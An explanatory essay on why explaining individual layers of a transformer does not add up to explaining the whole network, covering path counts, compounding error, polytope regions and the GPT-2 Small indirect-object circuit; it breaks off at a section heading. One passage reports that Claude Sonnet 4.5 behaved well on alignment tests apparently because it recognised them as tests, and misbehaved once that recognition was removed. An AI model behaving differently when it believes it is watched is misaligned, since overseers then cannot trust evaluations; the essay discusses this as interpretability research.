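# Why explaining one layer does not add up to explaining a deep network

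## What it means to explain a layer, and to explain a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the area of machine-learning research that studies how trained neural networks work internally. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a training process has adjusted until the network performs well. A person can learn almost nothing by reading these numbers, so researchers try to recover the procedure that the weights carry out, roughly as an engineer might work out what a compiled program does without its source code.

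Each layer of a network transforms the output of the layer before it. Much of the field's progress has come from studying single layers, which researchers can often rewrite as a set of parts with recognisable roles. Combining those accounts into an explanation of the whole network has proved much harder, partly for simple arithmetical reasons.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". To do this, it has to use the plural noun "keys" and ignore the closer singular noun, "cabinet".

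At each token position the model keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on the 2021 paper that introduced this description, writes one layer as two additions. In slightly simplified notation:

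x′ = x + Σ h(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Each h is an attention head, a unit that moves information between positions. Its QK part determines which positions it reads from, and its OV part determines what it copies from them. In the example, a head at "cabinet" might copy from "keys" the fact that the subject is plural. The m is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position separately through a nonlinearity, a function that does more than scale and add. It might turn "plural subject, noun phrase finished" into "plural verb next".

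"Plural subject" in that sentence is a feature, meaning a direction or unit in the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) that represents something recognisable. This definition is loose. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation breaks up into, whatever those turn out to be. If any function of the input counted as a feature, "car" would count, but so would "car or cat", which looks like an arbitrary mixture.

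Networks also seem to store more features than their vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions must then overlap, so a reading of "plural subject" might pick up a little of "this text is in French". Partly for that reason, researchers look for a decomposition, which rewrites a layer or a whole network as a set of simpler parts. A decomposition of the MLP above might replace its two large tables of weights with a few thousand small rules like the "plural verb next" rule.

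### Why explaining might cost more than running

A twelve-layer network runs in twelve steps, and each step needs only the output of the previous one. So if someone has explained all twelve layers, it is not obvious what is left to explain.

One answer, which can be tested on real networks, is that whether explanations of single layers add up to an explanation of the network depends on what passes between the layers. If the vectors between layers consist of features that people understand, the explanation of layer 5 can start from "given a plural subject" and ignore how layers 1 to 4 detected the subject. With ten rules per layer, a twelve-layer network can then be explained with 120 rules.

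Now suppose a reader can't interpret the vectors passed between layers. The reader can then explain a part of layer 5 only in terms of the parts of layer 4 that feed it, those only in terms of layer 3, and so on back to the words. If each layer has ten parts, and each part draws on all ten in the layer before, the number of chains grows tenfold with each layer and reaches 10¹² after twelve layers. The network doesn't have to follow each chain separately, because every layer sums all the contributions into one vector and passes on only the sum. The reader can't do the same without understanding what the sum means.

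Olah makes a similar point about ordinary programs. The statement y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Engineers can understand large programs, even those with more possible inputs than anyone could examine, because the code describes the behaviour without listing every case. But they must first divide the computer's memory into variables that each have a meaning, and Olah considers the equivalent step the central task for understanding neural networks. The exception is the transformer without MLPs, where linearity lets researchers describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs and skip the variables in between, though the number of paths to describe multiplies with depth.

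Explaining a network case by case works poorly for the same reason. Many networks use the ReLU, a nonlinearity that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *REALM* (2026), a paper on interpretable substitutes for such networks, starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into cells and computes a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) within each cell. Each map is easy to write down, but the number of cells grows rapidly with depth, and a trained network may have a separate cell for nearly every example. The maps then explain each prediction exactly but explain very little about the network as a whole.

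People tend to confuse three failures. The first is growth in the number of terms. The second is compounding error, where each layer's explanation is slightly wrong and its errors feed into later layers. The third is a mismatch of units, where the parts a researcher found in one layer are not the parts the next layer uses. For example, a decomposition of layer 4 might contain a "plural noun" feature while layer 5 responds to "plural noun that is the subject", which exists only as a combination of several earlier contributions. Or layers 4 and 5 might each perform half of the computation that detects a plural subject, so that neither half is recognizable on its own.

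These failures can occur separately. An exact decomposition has no error to compound, but it may still have far too many terms. Even if each layer has a short, accurate explanation, translating from one layer's explanation to the next may take a description as long as the weights the explanations were supposed to replace.

### How far small errors can grow

Compounding error has a simple upper bound. Let F₁, …, F_L be the layers of the network and G₁, …, G_L the explained versions of them. Run both on the same input, and let eᵢ be the distance between the two vectors, xᵢ in the network and yᵢ in the explanation, after layer i. Assume that each explained layer differs from the real one by at most ε, and that each real layer stretches the distance between two vectors by a factor of at most K. (Mathematicians call K a Lipschitz constant.) The error after layer i then has two sources, the old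 error as the layer stretches it and the new error that the layer's own explanation introduces:

eᵢ ≤ ‖Fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) − Fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖Fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) − Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)‖ ≤ K·eᵢ₋₁ + ε

The error starts at zero, so it is at most ε after one layer, ε(1 + K) after two, and after all L layers

e_L ≤ ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1))

With ε = 0.01 and twelve layers, the total is at most 0.12 if K = 1 and at most about 2.57 if K = 1.5. Doubling the depth to 24 layers doubles the first bound to 0.24 but raises the second to about 337. Reducing the twelve-layer bound for K = 1.5 to 0.12 would require an error below 0.0005 in every layer.

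*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) gives two rules that help estimate a realistic K. Stretch factors multiply when one function feeds another, and they add when two functions are summed. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, and the input passes through with a factor of 1, so the upper bound these rules give on K can never be below 1. The layer does one such addition for the attention heads and another for the MLP, so the bound reaches 1.5 when each of the two blocks has a stretch factor of only about 0.22.

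*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that self-attention has no finite K unless one limits the size of its inputs. The paper treats this as harmless in practice because a model has a finite set of possible inputs, which seems fair. Even so, K always applies only to a stated range of inputs.

The assumption about ε is easier to overlook. In the derivation, the real layer and its explanation have to agree on yᵢ₋₁, a vector that the explanation itself produced. Researchers usually fit their substitutes to the vectors that the real network produces. After a few layers of accumulated error, the explained version may be working on vectors unlike any that went into the fitting, and an ε from the original vectors says little about what happens there. (One can instead measure ε on the real vectors, but then it is the explained layers whose stretching one has to limit.)

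The bound covers the worst case, in which every error points in the direction that later layers stretch most and all the errors line up. With K = 1, twelve errors of size 0.01 in unrelated directions would add up to about 0.035, not 0.12, and some of the errors may well lie in directions that have no effect on later layers. A large bound shows only that accuracy in each layer doesn't guarantee accuracy in the whole network, so how quickly errors grow in a real language model has to be measured.

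### A formal account of parts and wholes

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to define when explanations of parts combine into an explanation of the whole. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine, but the main ideas can be stated in plain words.

On this account, a model has two descriptions. Its syntax is a diagram of boxes and the wires that join them, and its semantics is what each box does, as a function or a matrix. An interpretation attaches human explanations to both the boxes in the diagram and the behaviour they implement, and the two sets of explanations must agree. If a researcher labels a box "finds the plural subject" because of where it sits, someone who studied only what the box does should arrive at the same label. Labels based only on the diagram are unchecked guesses. An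 explanation based only on behaviour covers what the model does but not how, so it would be identical for two models that reach the same answers by different means.

Agreement alone is easy to achieve, since "a mathematical function" is a correct label for every component. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that an explanation let one rebuild the component's behaviour to within a tolerance ε. They claim that rebuilding the individual components "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition".

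At zero tolerance this is true, and close to trivial, because the same functions in the same wiring give the same output. At any other tolerance it holds only up to the bound above. Twelve components in a row, each within 0.01 of the original, may be 0.12 or 2.57 apart at the output, and the definition does not determine which. The paper uses ε both for this tolerance and, elsewhere, for a tolerance on the behaviour of the whole model, which makes the two easy to confuse. Since the framework lets researchers choose how to measure error, they could require more precision in components whose errors later layers may stretch a lot. But the early layers would then need much tighter tolerances. With K = 1.5 and twelve layers, the bound multiplies an error in the first layer by about 86 before it reaches the output, so the first layer needs a tolerance about 86 times tighter than the last to keep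 its contribution to the bound no larger.

The paper gives more attention to the other two failures. It warns that an exponentially large diagram defeats the purpose, because no reader could put all the interactions together. It bases its hope on a 2025 result by Danhofer and colleagues that every efficiently computable function breaks down into a manageable number of small functions with only a few inputs each. But this result is about functions, and a trained network may compute the same function in a quite different way. Even where a neat decomposition exists, somebody has to find it.

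Gauderis and colleagues compare existing methods by how closely each must follow the original network's structure. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active substitute that researchers train to imitate one MLP's input-output behaviour. Because it must match that MLP, it cannot express a regularity that spans several layers. Methods that match only the output of the whole network can express such regularities, but then parts of the explanation need not correspond to particular parts of the original, so a claim about what layer 5 does needs separate support. This seems to be a real dilemma, and the framework describes it without offering a solution.

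### Four tests for an end-to-end account

An end-to-end account is an explanation that runs from input to output, covers all the parts that matter on a stated range of inputs, is much shorter than the weights, and has been checked. An explanation can meet any three of these conditions without meeting the fourth.

The range of inputs has to come first, because the other tests depend on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. An account of how a model handles "The keys to the cabinet" may not cover questions, lists or French. It is also uncertain whether narrow accounts can always be extended into a broad one. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, asked whether one might cover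 all the relevant data with small regions, each with a good explanation, and still have no explanation of the whole. The cells of a ReLU network are close to an example of this.

Accounts also differ in how much of the network they cover and in what happens to the rest. A researcher may identify three attention heads that carry the plural from "keys" to "cabinet" while every MLP in the model keeps running, unexplained. Even if the account is right about those heads, it doesn't explain the rest of the network.

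An explanation's length matters because a printout of the weights would pass every other test. Gauderis and colleagues show one way to measure length, using a toy classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. Described as a single block, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into an animal part and a colour part that share an intermediate step shortens the description to 1,824 bits, and removing an unneeded connection between the two parts shortens it to 1,744. The count doesn't include how hard the pieces are for a person to understand, which the researchers treat separately and admit is subjective.

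*From Approximation to Emergence* requires that an explanation predict new examples and be testable by intervention, which means changing something inside the network and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If the account of the plural feature at "cabinet" is right, removing that feature should push the model from "are" towards "is". Comparing outputs is weaker evidence, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this point to replacement models, in which researchers swap some of a network's components for more interpretable substitutes. Any resulting explanation is first an explanation of the substitute, and it carries over to the original only if the substitute is faithful, which matching outputs can't establish. The check needs to establish mechanistic faithfulness, the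 degree to which the explanation follows the steps the network takes.

### The dispute over whether anyone needs one

Many people in the field doubt that an end-to-end account is worth the effort. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent split between an "ambitious" camp, which wants a full explanatory science of networks, and a "pragmatic" one, which wants targeted interventions for particular cases. Simon, Kunin and colleagues also list compositionality, the idea that complex computations arise from simpler modular ones, among the core and often implicit assumptions of interpretability research. They want theorists to work out when it holds.

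*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, makes the pragmatic case most fully. The team had once aimed for complete reverse engineering but found progress disappointing, including its own. Some of its reasons are failures described above under other names, such as features that spread across several layers and a persistent approximation error in feature-finding methods that shows no sign of going away. The team also cites self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes one, making the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models also now write at length, use tools and act over many turns, so the algorithm to be explained is much bigger than one pass through the layers.

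The team's main example is a success that needed very little understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a single direction associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Google DeepMind concludes that near-complete reverse engineering is "not needed" for making advanced AI go well. Nanda had quantified the more modest aim a few months earlier. According to Wiblin's summary of Nanda's July 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to muddle through, provided other techniques fill the gaps.

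In an essay from the same month, Gao defends the goal of full understanding. Gao compares it to using a proper debugger, and partial methods to printing out a value here and there, which can leave a programmer with a false picture of the program for a long time. Gao also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works on present ones. But Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can think of, so the field has to measure its progress with weaker ones.

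One commenter on the essay thought the goal was unattainable even if a person only had to answer any given question about the model, with plenty of time to look things up. To be certain of an answer, that person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that overturns it, which requires understanding the whole model. The argument is strong, but it doesn't count only against Gao. The Sonnet 4.5 result needed only one direction because it showed that something was present. Showing that something is absent, such as a hidden aim that would surface on other inputs, requires ruling it out across the whole model, so explaining 90% of the concepts is not enough.

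## Counting the paths through an attention-only transformer

A transformer without MLPs is the simplest model for studying how the number of terms grows, because researchers can write out every path exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does this for small language models with zero, one and two layers, typically with twelve attention heads per layer.

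### Multiplying out the layers

Even without MLPs, such a model isn't linear, because the attention pattern each head computes changes with the text. This pattern is a table of how strongly each position reads from the positions before it. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run the model once to record all the patterns, then run it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. In the second run, each head only moves vectors between positions and multiplies them by a fixed matrix, so the model's output is a linear function of the input tokens.

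Let E be the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and U the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Let Hᵢ be the sum of the heads in layer i. A layer adds its heads' output to its input, so it multiplies the residual stream by (1 + Hᵢ), where 1 stands for leaving the vector unchanged. The three models are then

zero layers: UE

one layer: U(1 + H₁)E = UE + UH₁E

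two layers: U(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁)E = UE + UH₁E + UH₂E + UH₂H₁E

Since each H is a sum of twelve heads, the terms on the right split further into one term, or path, for each choice of heads.

UE is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, which doesn't pass through any attention head. It can express only how likely one token is to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It is the only path in a zero-layer model.

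A term with one head links three tokens: an earlier token that the head reads from, the current token, and a possible next token whose score the head changes. For example, when "keep" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "in", a head can raise the score of "mind". Elhage and colleagues could read such triples from the weights, and found characteristic mistakes among them. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay", because it stores which tokens to attend to and which next tokens to raise in two separate tables. In one of the one-layer models, ten of the twelve heads mainly copied, raising the score of whatever token they attended to.

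Elhage and colleagues say they understand the one-layer model in the way one understands a giant linear regression, with no mystery left about the algorithm but too much for anyone to hold in mind. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. The direct path needs one table and each head needs two, which comes to about 62 billion entries for a model with roughly 80 million weights. The account is exact and runs from input to output, but it contains almost 800 times as many numbers as the model itself.

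### The number of paths

At each layer, a path goes through one of the h heads or around all of them, so a transformer with L layers has (1 + h)^L paths. Two layers of twelve heads give 13² = 169 paths, made up of the direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. Twelve layers of twelve heads give 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³. More than three quarters of those pass through at least eleven heads, so most paths are nearly as complicated as possible.

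The model computes the sum of all 2.3 × 10¹³ paths by running each of its 144 heads once, much as one can compute 13¹² without expanding (1 + 12)¹² term by term. A person reading one path per second would need about 740,000 years to read them all.

Sorting the paths by size and studying only the largest is difficult because real transformers rescale the residual stream each time a layer reads it, by an amount that depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues leave this rescaling out of their equations, but they note that it makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

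### How heads in different layers combine

A head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it could read from, and it attends most strongly where the key matches the query. It then copies a third vector, the value, from the positions it attends to. An earlier head can affect the query, key or value, and these three cases are called Q-, K- and V-composition.

In V-composition, the later head copies something that the earlier head has moved. The two behave like a single extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If one head reads from the previous clause and another from the subject of a clause, together they can read from the subject of the previous clause. The 144 two-head paths above are all virtual heads.

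Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and they don't reduce to a single movement of information. The count of 169 omits them because it treats the attention patterns as frozen. Explaining the pattern of one second-layer head requires expanding both its query and its key, each of which is a sum of thirteen contributions (the original token and twelve heads). This gives another 169 terms for every head in the layer. In a twelve-layer model, the attention scores of a single head in the last layer would have 13²², or about 3 × 10²⁴, terms, even with all the earlier patterns frozen. The figure of 2.3 × 10¹³ therefore covers only the easier half of the problem, and explaining how attention patterns form in large models has become a separate research topic.

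### An induction head, step by step

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, heads in different layers combined mainly for one purpose, which was to continue repeated sequences. Suppose the text so far is "violet seven lamp violet". If it is repeating itself, the next token is "seven". The model gets there as follows:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "seven", it writes a vector into the residual stream that means roughly "the previous token was violet".
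2. At the second "violet", a head in the second layer computes a query from the current token, "violet".
3. This head computes its keys partly from what the first-layer head wrote. The key at "seven" therefore matches the query, and the head attends to "seven". This is K-composition.
4. The head's OV part copies "seven" and raises its score as the next token.

The second-layer head is an induction head. A one-layer model can copy "seven" too, but only if "seven" was a plausible successor to "violet" in the training data. The induction head needs only the repetition. Elhage and colleagues tested this with sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right positions. They also checked the weights. If the explanation is correct, the matrices for matching and for copying should both map tokens to themselves,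 and so have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures.

This is a good example of a computation that people understand across two layers, but the original account needed a correction. Because of a software bug, the original diagram of which heads feed which showed too little composition. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism did not change, but the researchers had missed some of the connections in a model with only 24 heads.

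### How many of the paths matter

A model never computes its paths separately, so one can't measure a path's contribution just by deleting it. Elhage and colleagues found a way to delete all the paths of a given length at once. They record the attention patterns in a normal run and hold them fixed in the runs that follow. In the first of those, they save each head's output but add zero to the residual stream instead, so only the direct path reaches the end. In each later run, they save the new outputs and add the ones saved from the run before, which brings in the paths through one head, then those through two, and so on. The drop in the model's loss (its prediction error) from one run to the next measures how much the newly added paths contribute. A model with L layers needs only L + 2 runs, however many paths it has.

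In the two-layer model, the 144 virtual heads together made only a small difference. Most of the benefit from heads came from the second-layer heads acting alone. The 25 paths without virtual heads therefore account for nearly all of the model's performance, which leaves far fewer paths to study than the full 169.

But the experiment removes only V-composition. The frozen patterns come from the intact model, so the induction heads still attend to the right tokens. They rely on a first-layer head to do this, and the experiment leaves that head's effect on the patterns in place. Elhage and colleagues also suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models, which have many more of them because the number of pairs grows with the square of the depth and the number of triples with its cube. Virtual heads may also suit tasks too small to justify a whole head, such as checking whether a text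 is in the past tense.

### Why the method stops at MLPs

MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but they are nonlinear, so multiplying out the layers doesn't work for them. One could also freeze an MLP with ReLUs by recording which neurons are on for a given input and keeping that list fixed. The MLP is then linear, and each neuron becomes one more part that a path can go through. But with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons per layer, a typical size for a small model, the number of paths through twelve layers rises to about 10⁵⁵.

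The frozen list is also valid only for inputs that switch on the same neurons. A layer of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, each with its own linear map. Attention patterns change with the input too, but Elhage and colleagues could trace them back to tokens through the QK part. To do the same for neurons, they would have needed to know what each neuron responds to, and they could interpret few of them.

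One way around this is to replace the MLP with a transcoder, whose features are easier to interpret than neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) does this for a one-layer model and multiplies out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turns the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million, many of them useless or harmful. For example, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Such connections arise because a huge number of them have to pass through a residual stream with 256 dimensions.

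This complicates reading the largest entries in a table, as Elhage and colleagues did. Turner and colleagues instead ranked connections by their estimated effect on the output. Removing the bottom 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3. But when they kept only about as many connections as there were original parameters, the model became much worse. They conclude that tens of millions of connections remain to be interpreted for a single layer.

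### Regions of the input space

The figure of 2ⁿ is a maximum, and a single layer can't always reach it. Each neuron divides the input space with a flat boundary, on one side of which it is on. Three neurons reading two numbers draw three lines in a plane, and three lines make at most seven regions, not eight. In general, m neurons with n inputs make at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. This equals 2^m only if there are no more neurons than inputs. For 3,072 neurons reading a vector of 768 numbers, it is around 10⁷⁴⁹, where 2^m would be around 10⁹²⁵. No reader would notice the improvement.

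*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless proposed these regions, which are polytopes (shapes with flat sides), as a basis for explaining networks. It labels each region with a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. Neighbouring regions differ in a single neuron, so they usually have similar linear maps and can be studied in groups. Many clusters of these strings in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, had a recognisable meaning. In an image classifier, the boundaries between regions were denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. The difference was small, but it was absent in an untrained network.

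Black and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to the proposal. A direction that means "plural" everywhere is much more convenient than one that means "plural" only in certain regions, and they say they are unsure whether the gains outweigh this drawback.

Trained networks may have far fewer regions than they could. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that the average number of regions in a randomly initialised network grows roughly as Nⁿ/n!, where N is the total number of neurons and n the number of inputs. Depth doesn't appear in the formula, although the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. To create many regions, neurons would have to switch on and off repeatedly along a line through the input space, which requires steep or finely coordinated responses that training seldom produces. Hanin and Rolnick also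 trained a network with 96 neurons to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task that rewards many regions. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training never changed the count by more than a small factor.

This result counters the claim that depth by itself makes the number of regions explode. There may still be too many regions to read, though, because n is in the exponent. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments counted regions along lines and in two-dimensional slices. Some of their networks for images of handwritten digits had fewer neurons than inputs, and in that case their bound for the whole input space is again 2^N. More recently, *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) derived upper and lower bounds on the number of regions for whole transformers with attention. The lower bound relies on specially constructed weights, so it shows that a transformer can have that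 many regions, but trained ones may have fewer.

Measurements on language models suggest that most boundaries have little effect on the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the residual stream after the first layer for two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". They moved in small steps from one vector to the other and ran the rest of the model at each step. For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. In a model with half a billion parameters, hundreds or thousands of gates (the on/off parts of its MLP) in the last layer alone changed sign along the way. The jumps were sharper in larger models and absent in untrained ones.

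So a description with far fewer regions might capture what the model does, if someone can find it. Janiak and colleagues call their evidence on the size of these regions indirect. They observed that the output stays stable but did not identify the computation that keeps it stable.

### Naming paths from a single run

If there are too many paths for anyone to read, one alternative is to extract the important ones for a particular prompt. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents a method called Unpack that does this for attention and MLPs together, without training a substitute or altering the model's activations. Unpack treats both as lookups. An attention head selects positions and adds up their values, and an MLP selects neurons and adds up the vectors those neurons write.

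Unpack first measures how much each component's output raised or lowered the predicted token's score. Working backwards, it divides each component's credit among the positions or neurons it selected, according to how much each contributed to the component's output. It then divides each of those shares among the earlier components responsible for the selection. If the component is a head, the earlier components can act through its query, key or value. Unpack repeats these steps back to the input tokens, dropping any branch whose credit falls below a small threshold. The result is a list of paths, each with a signed number.

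Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2 Small with sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", for which other researchers had already worked out much of the circuit. The correct name received the most credit of any input token on 97% of 100 prompts, compared with 21% when the procedure followed only the keys. They also started the procedure from individual heads to test whether it found three known types of connection between heads. The expected heads were among the top 100 contributors at least 95% of the time and typically ranked between first and third.

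Those ranks leave out the first-layer heads, which receive large amounts of credit whatever the task. Among the contributors to the heads that copy the correct name, the five strongest first-layer heads each received between 9% and 13% of the credit, while one of the heads known to matter received 1.5%. That head stood out when compared with control prompts containing three different names, where its share fell by more than half while the first-layer heads remained as prominent. Someone with only one prompt and no known circuit to look for would probably have picked the wrong heads.

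The evidence is stronger for individual links than for long paths. In five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues cut components off from the later attention layers or MLPs that read them and measured how much worse the model became. Cutting off the components that Unpack scored highest generally did the most damage, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. But Unpack computes these scores before its backward recursion, so the test doesn't check the paths that the recursion builds from them. The number of paths also still multiplies with depth, so Unpack drops weak branches and stores at most 2,000 paths per starting point, which could discard a mechanism that consists of many weak paths.

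Everything Unpack reports also depends on the attention patterns and active neurons of one input. These differ between prompts, and the method doesn't show which paths two prompts would share or what would happen if something inside the model changed. Suppose an earlier head switched off a neuron that would have raised the score of "Bob". The neuron is inactive, so it receives no credit and passes none back to the head, even though the model might have answered "Bob" without that head.

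## Circuits for single tasks, in GPT-2 small and in weight-sparse transformers

Only a few of the trillions of paths through a transformer should matter for any one behaviour. Researchers therefore often choose a single behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and look for its circuit, the subset of parts and connections said to carry it out. A circuit covers a family of similar prompts, unlike an attribution graph, which covers only one, but it leaves out what the model does on other text.

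In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) explain why researchers study circuits for one task at a time. Researchers have reverse-engineered a few small models on all their training inputs, but doing the same for a language model is currently intractable. Conmy and colleagues call it a "speculative goal" to explain a whole model by describing all its circuits and how they compose.

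### Twenty-six heads that choose between two names

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The sentences were generated from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. The model gave the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

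A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and answering with the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the 144 heads do roughly this, in the following order:

1. Two heads in early layers copy information about each token to the token after it. The vector at "went" then records that "John" came just before.
2. At the second "John", three heads attend to the first "John", and four induction heads attend to "went". Both groups write a signal that the name is a repeat and where it occurred before.
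3. At the final "to", four heads read this signal from the second "John" and write it into the queries of later heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John".
4. Three "name mover" heads attend to the names, mostly to "Mary" because of the previous step, and copy what they attend to into the output.

Another two heads counteract the name movers by lowering the score of "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The last eight heads are backups, which do little of the name movers' work until a researcher removes the name movers.

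The signal that passes from step 2 to step 4 is mostly about position. Wang and colleagues found this by replacing the outputs of the four heads in step 3 with their outputs on altered sentences. When the altered sentence reversed the position of the repeated name but kept the name, the average score difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher score. When it reversed the name but kept the position, the difference fell only to 1.77. An intermediate variable like this shortens a multi-layer explanation, since one can describe the name movers as avoiding a marked position without describing how earlier heads marked it. But Wang and colleagues did not work out how the vectors encode the position.

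### Tracing the circuit backwards

They found the heads by starting at the output and working back, with a technique they call path patching. It measures how much one head affects a chosen receiver, such as the output or another head's query, without going through any other head:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save what every head outputs.
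2. Run the original sentence again with all heads frozen at their saved outputs, except the head under study, which gets its output from the copy. Save what the receiver would now take in.
3. Run the original sentence a last time, giving the receiver that saved input and letting everything after it run normally.

A large drop in the score difference means that the head matters to the receiver. The method identified the name movers when the receiver was the output, and the heads in step 3 of the circuit when the receiver was the name movers' queries. It continued in this way back to the first layers. Each search compares at most 144 heads, so the work grows with the number of receivers, not the number of paths. However, the method can miss a path with many weak links.

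Wang and colleagues then tested what each group does. For instance, a name mover that attended fully to a name would put that name among the model's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

To check the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues "knock out" heads by replacing their outputs with an average over sentences that have three unrelated names. Let F(C) be the average score difference when only the heads in circuit C work normally, and let M be the whole model. They require the circuit to meet three criteria.

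Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay close when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If the model has two mechanisms for the task and the circuit contains one, knocking out that one cripples the circuit but not the model. The backups are a case of this. Removing all three name movers reduced the model's score difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. There are about 67 million subsets of 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues could only sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. A search that deliberately looked for bad subsets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original effect, and the subsets mixed heads from several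 groups in ways nobody could interpret.

Minimality requires every head to matter when some set of other heads is removed. All 26 heads passed, though some contributed only about 1% of the original score difference.

A simpler circuit with 13 heads, lacking the backups, the negative heads and a few others, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. But it did worse on completeness, so high faithfulness is weak evidence that a circuit contains all the relevant parts. The other two criteria also have problems. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván give examples of incomplete circuits that become complete when one removes components, and of circuits that pass all three tests even though they contain a smaller circuit that also passes. One reason may be that the completeness test only knocks out subsets of the circuit, so a smaller circuit has fewer tests to pass.

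### What the circuit leaves out

All 26 components are attention heads. The MLPs run normally throughout these tests, so the 87% includes whatever they contribute. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all eleven at once reduced the score difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. These MLPs evidently do something necessary, but Wang and colleagues left it to later work to find out what. The researchers also did not explain why the heads in step 3 attend where they do.

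The account did predict a weakness. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" a third time instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%. This is better evidence than the 87%, because it comes from new examples and the intact model. But the heads in step 3 also attended to the second "Mary", which was absent from the original sentences, and the circuit doesn't describe what happens then.

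### Automating the search

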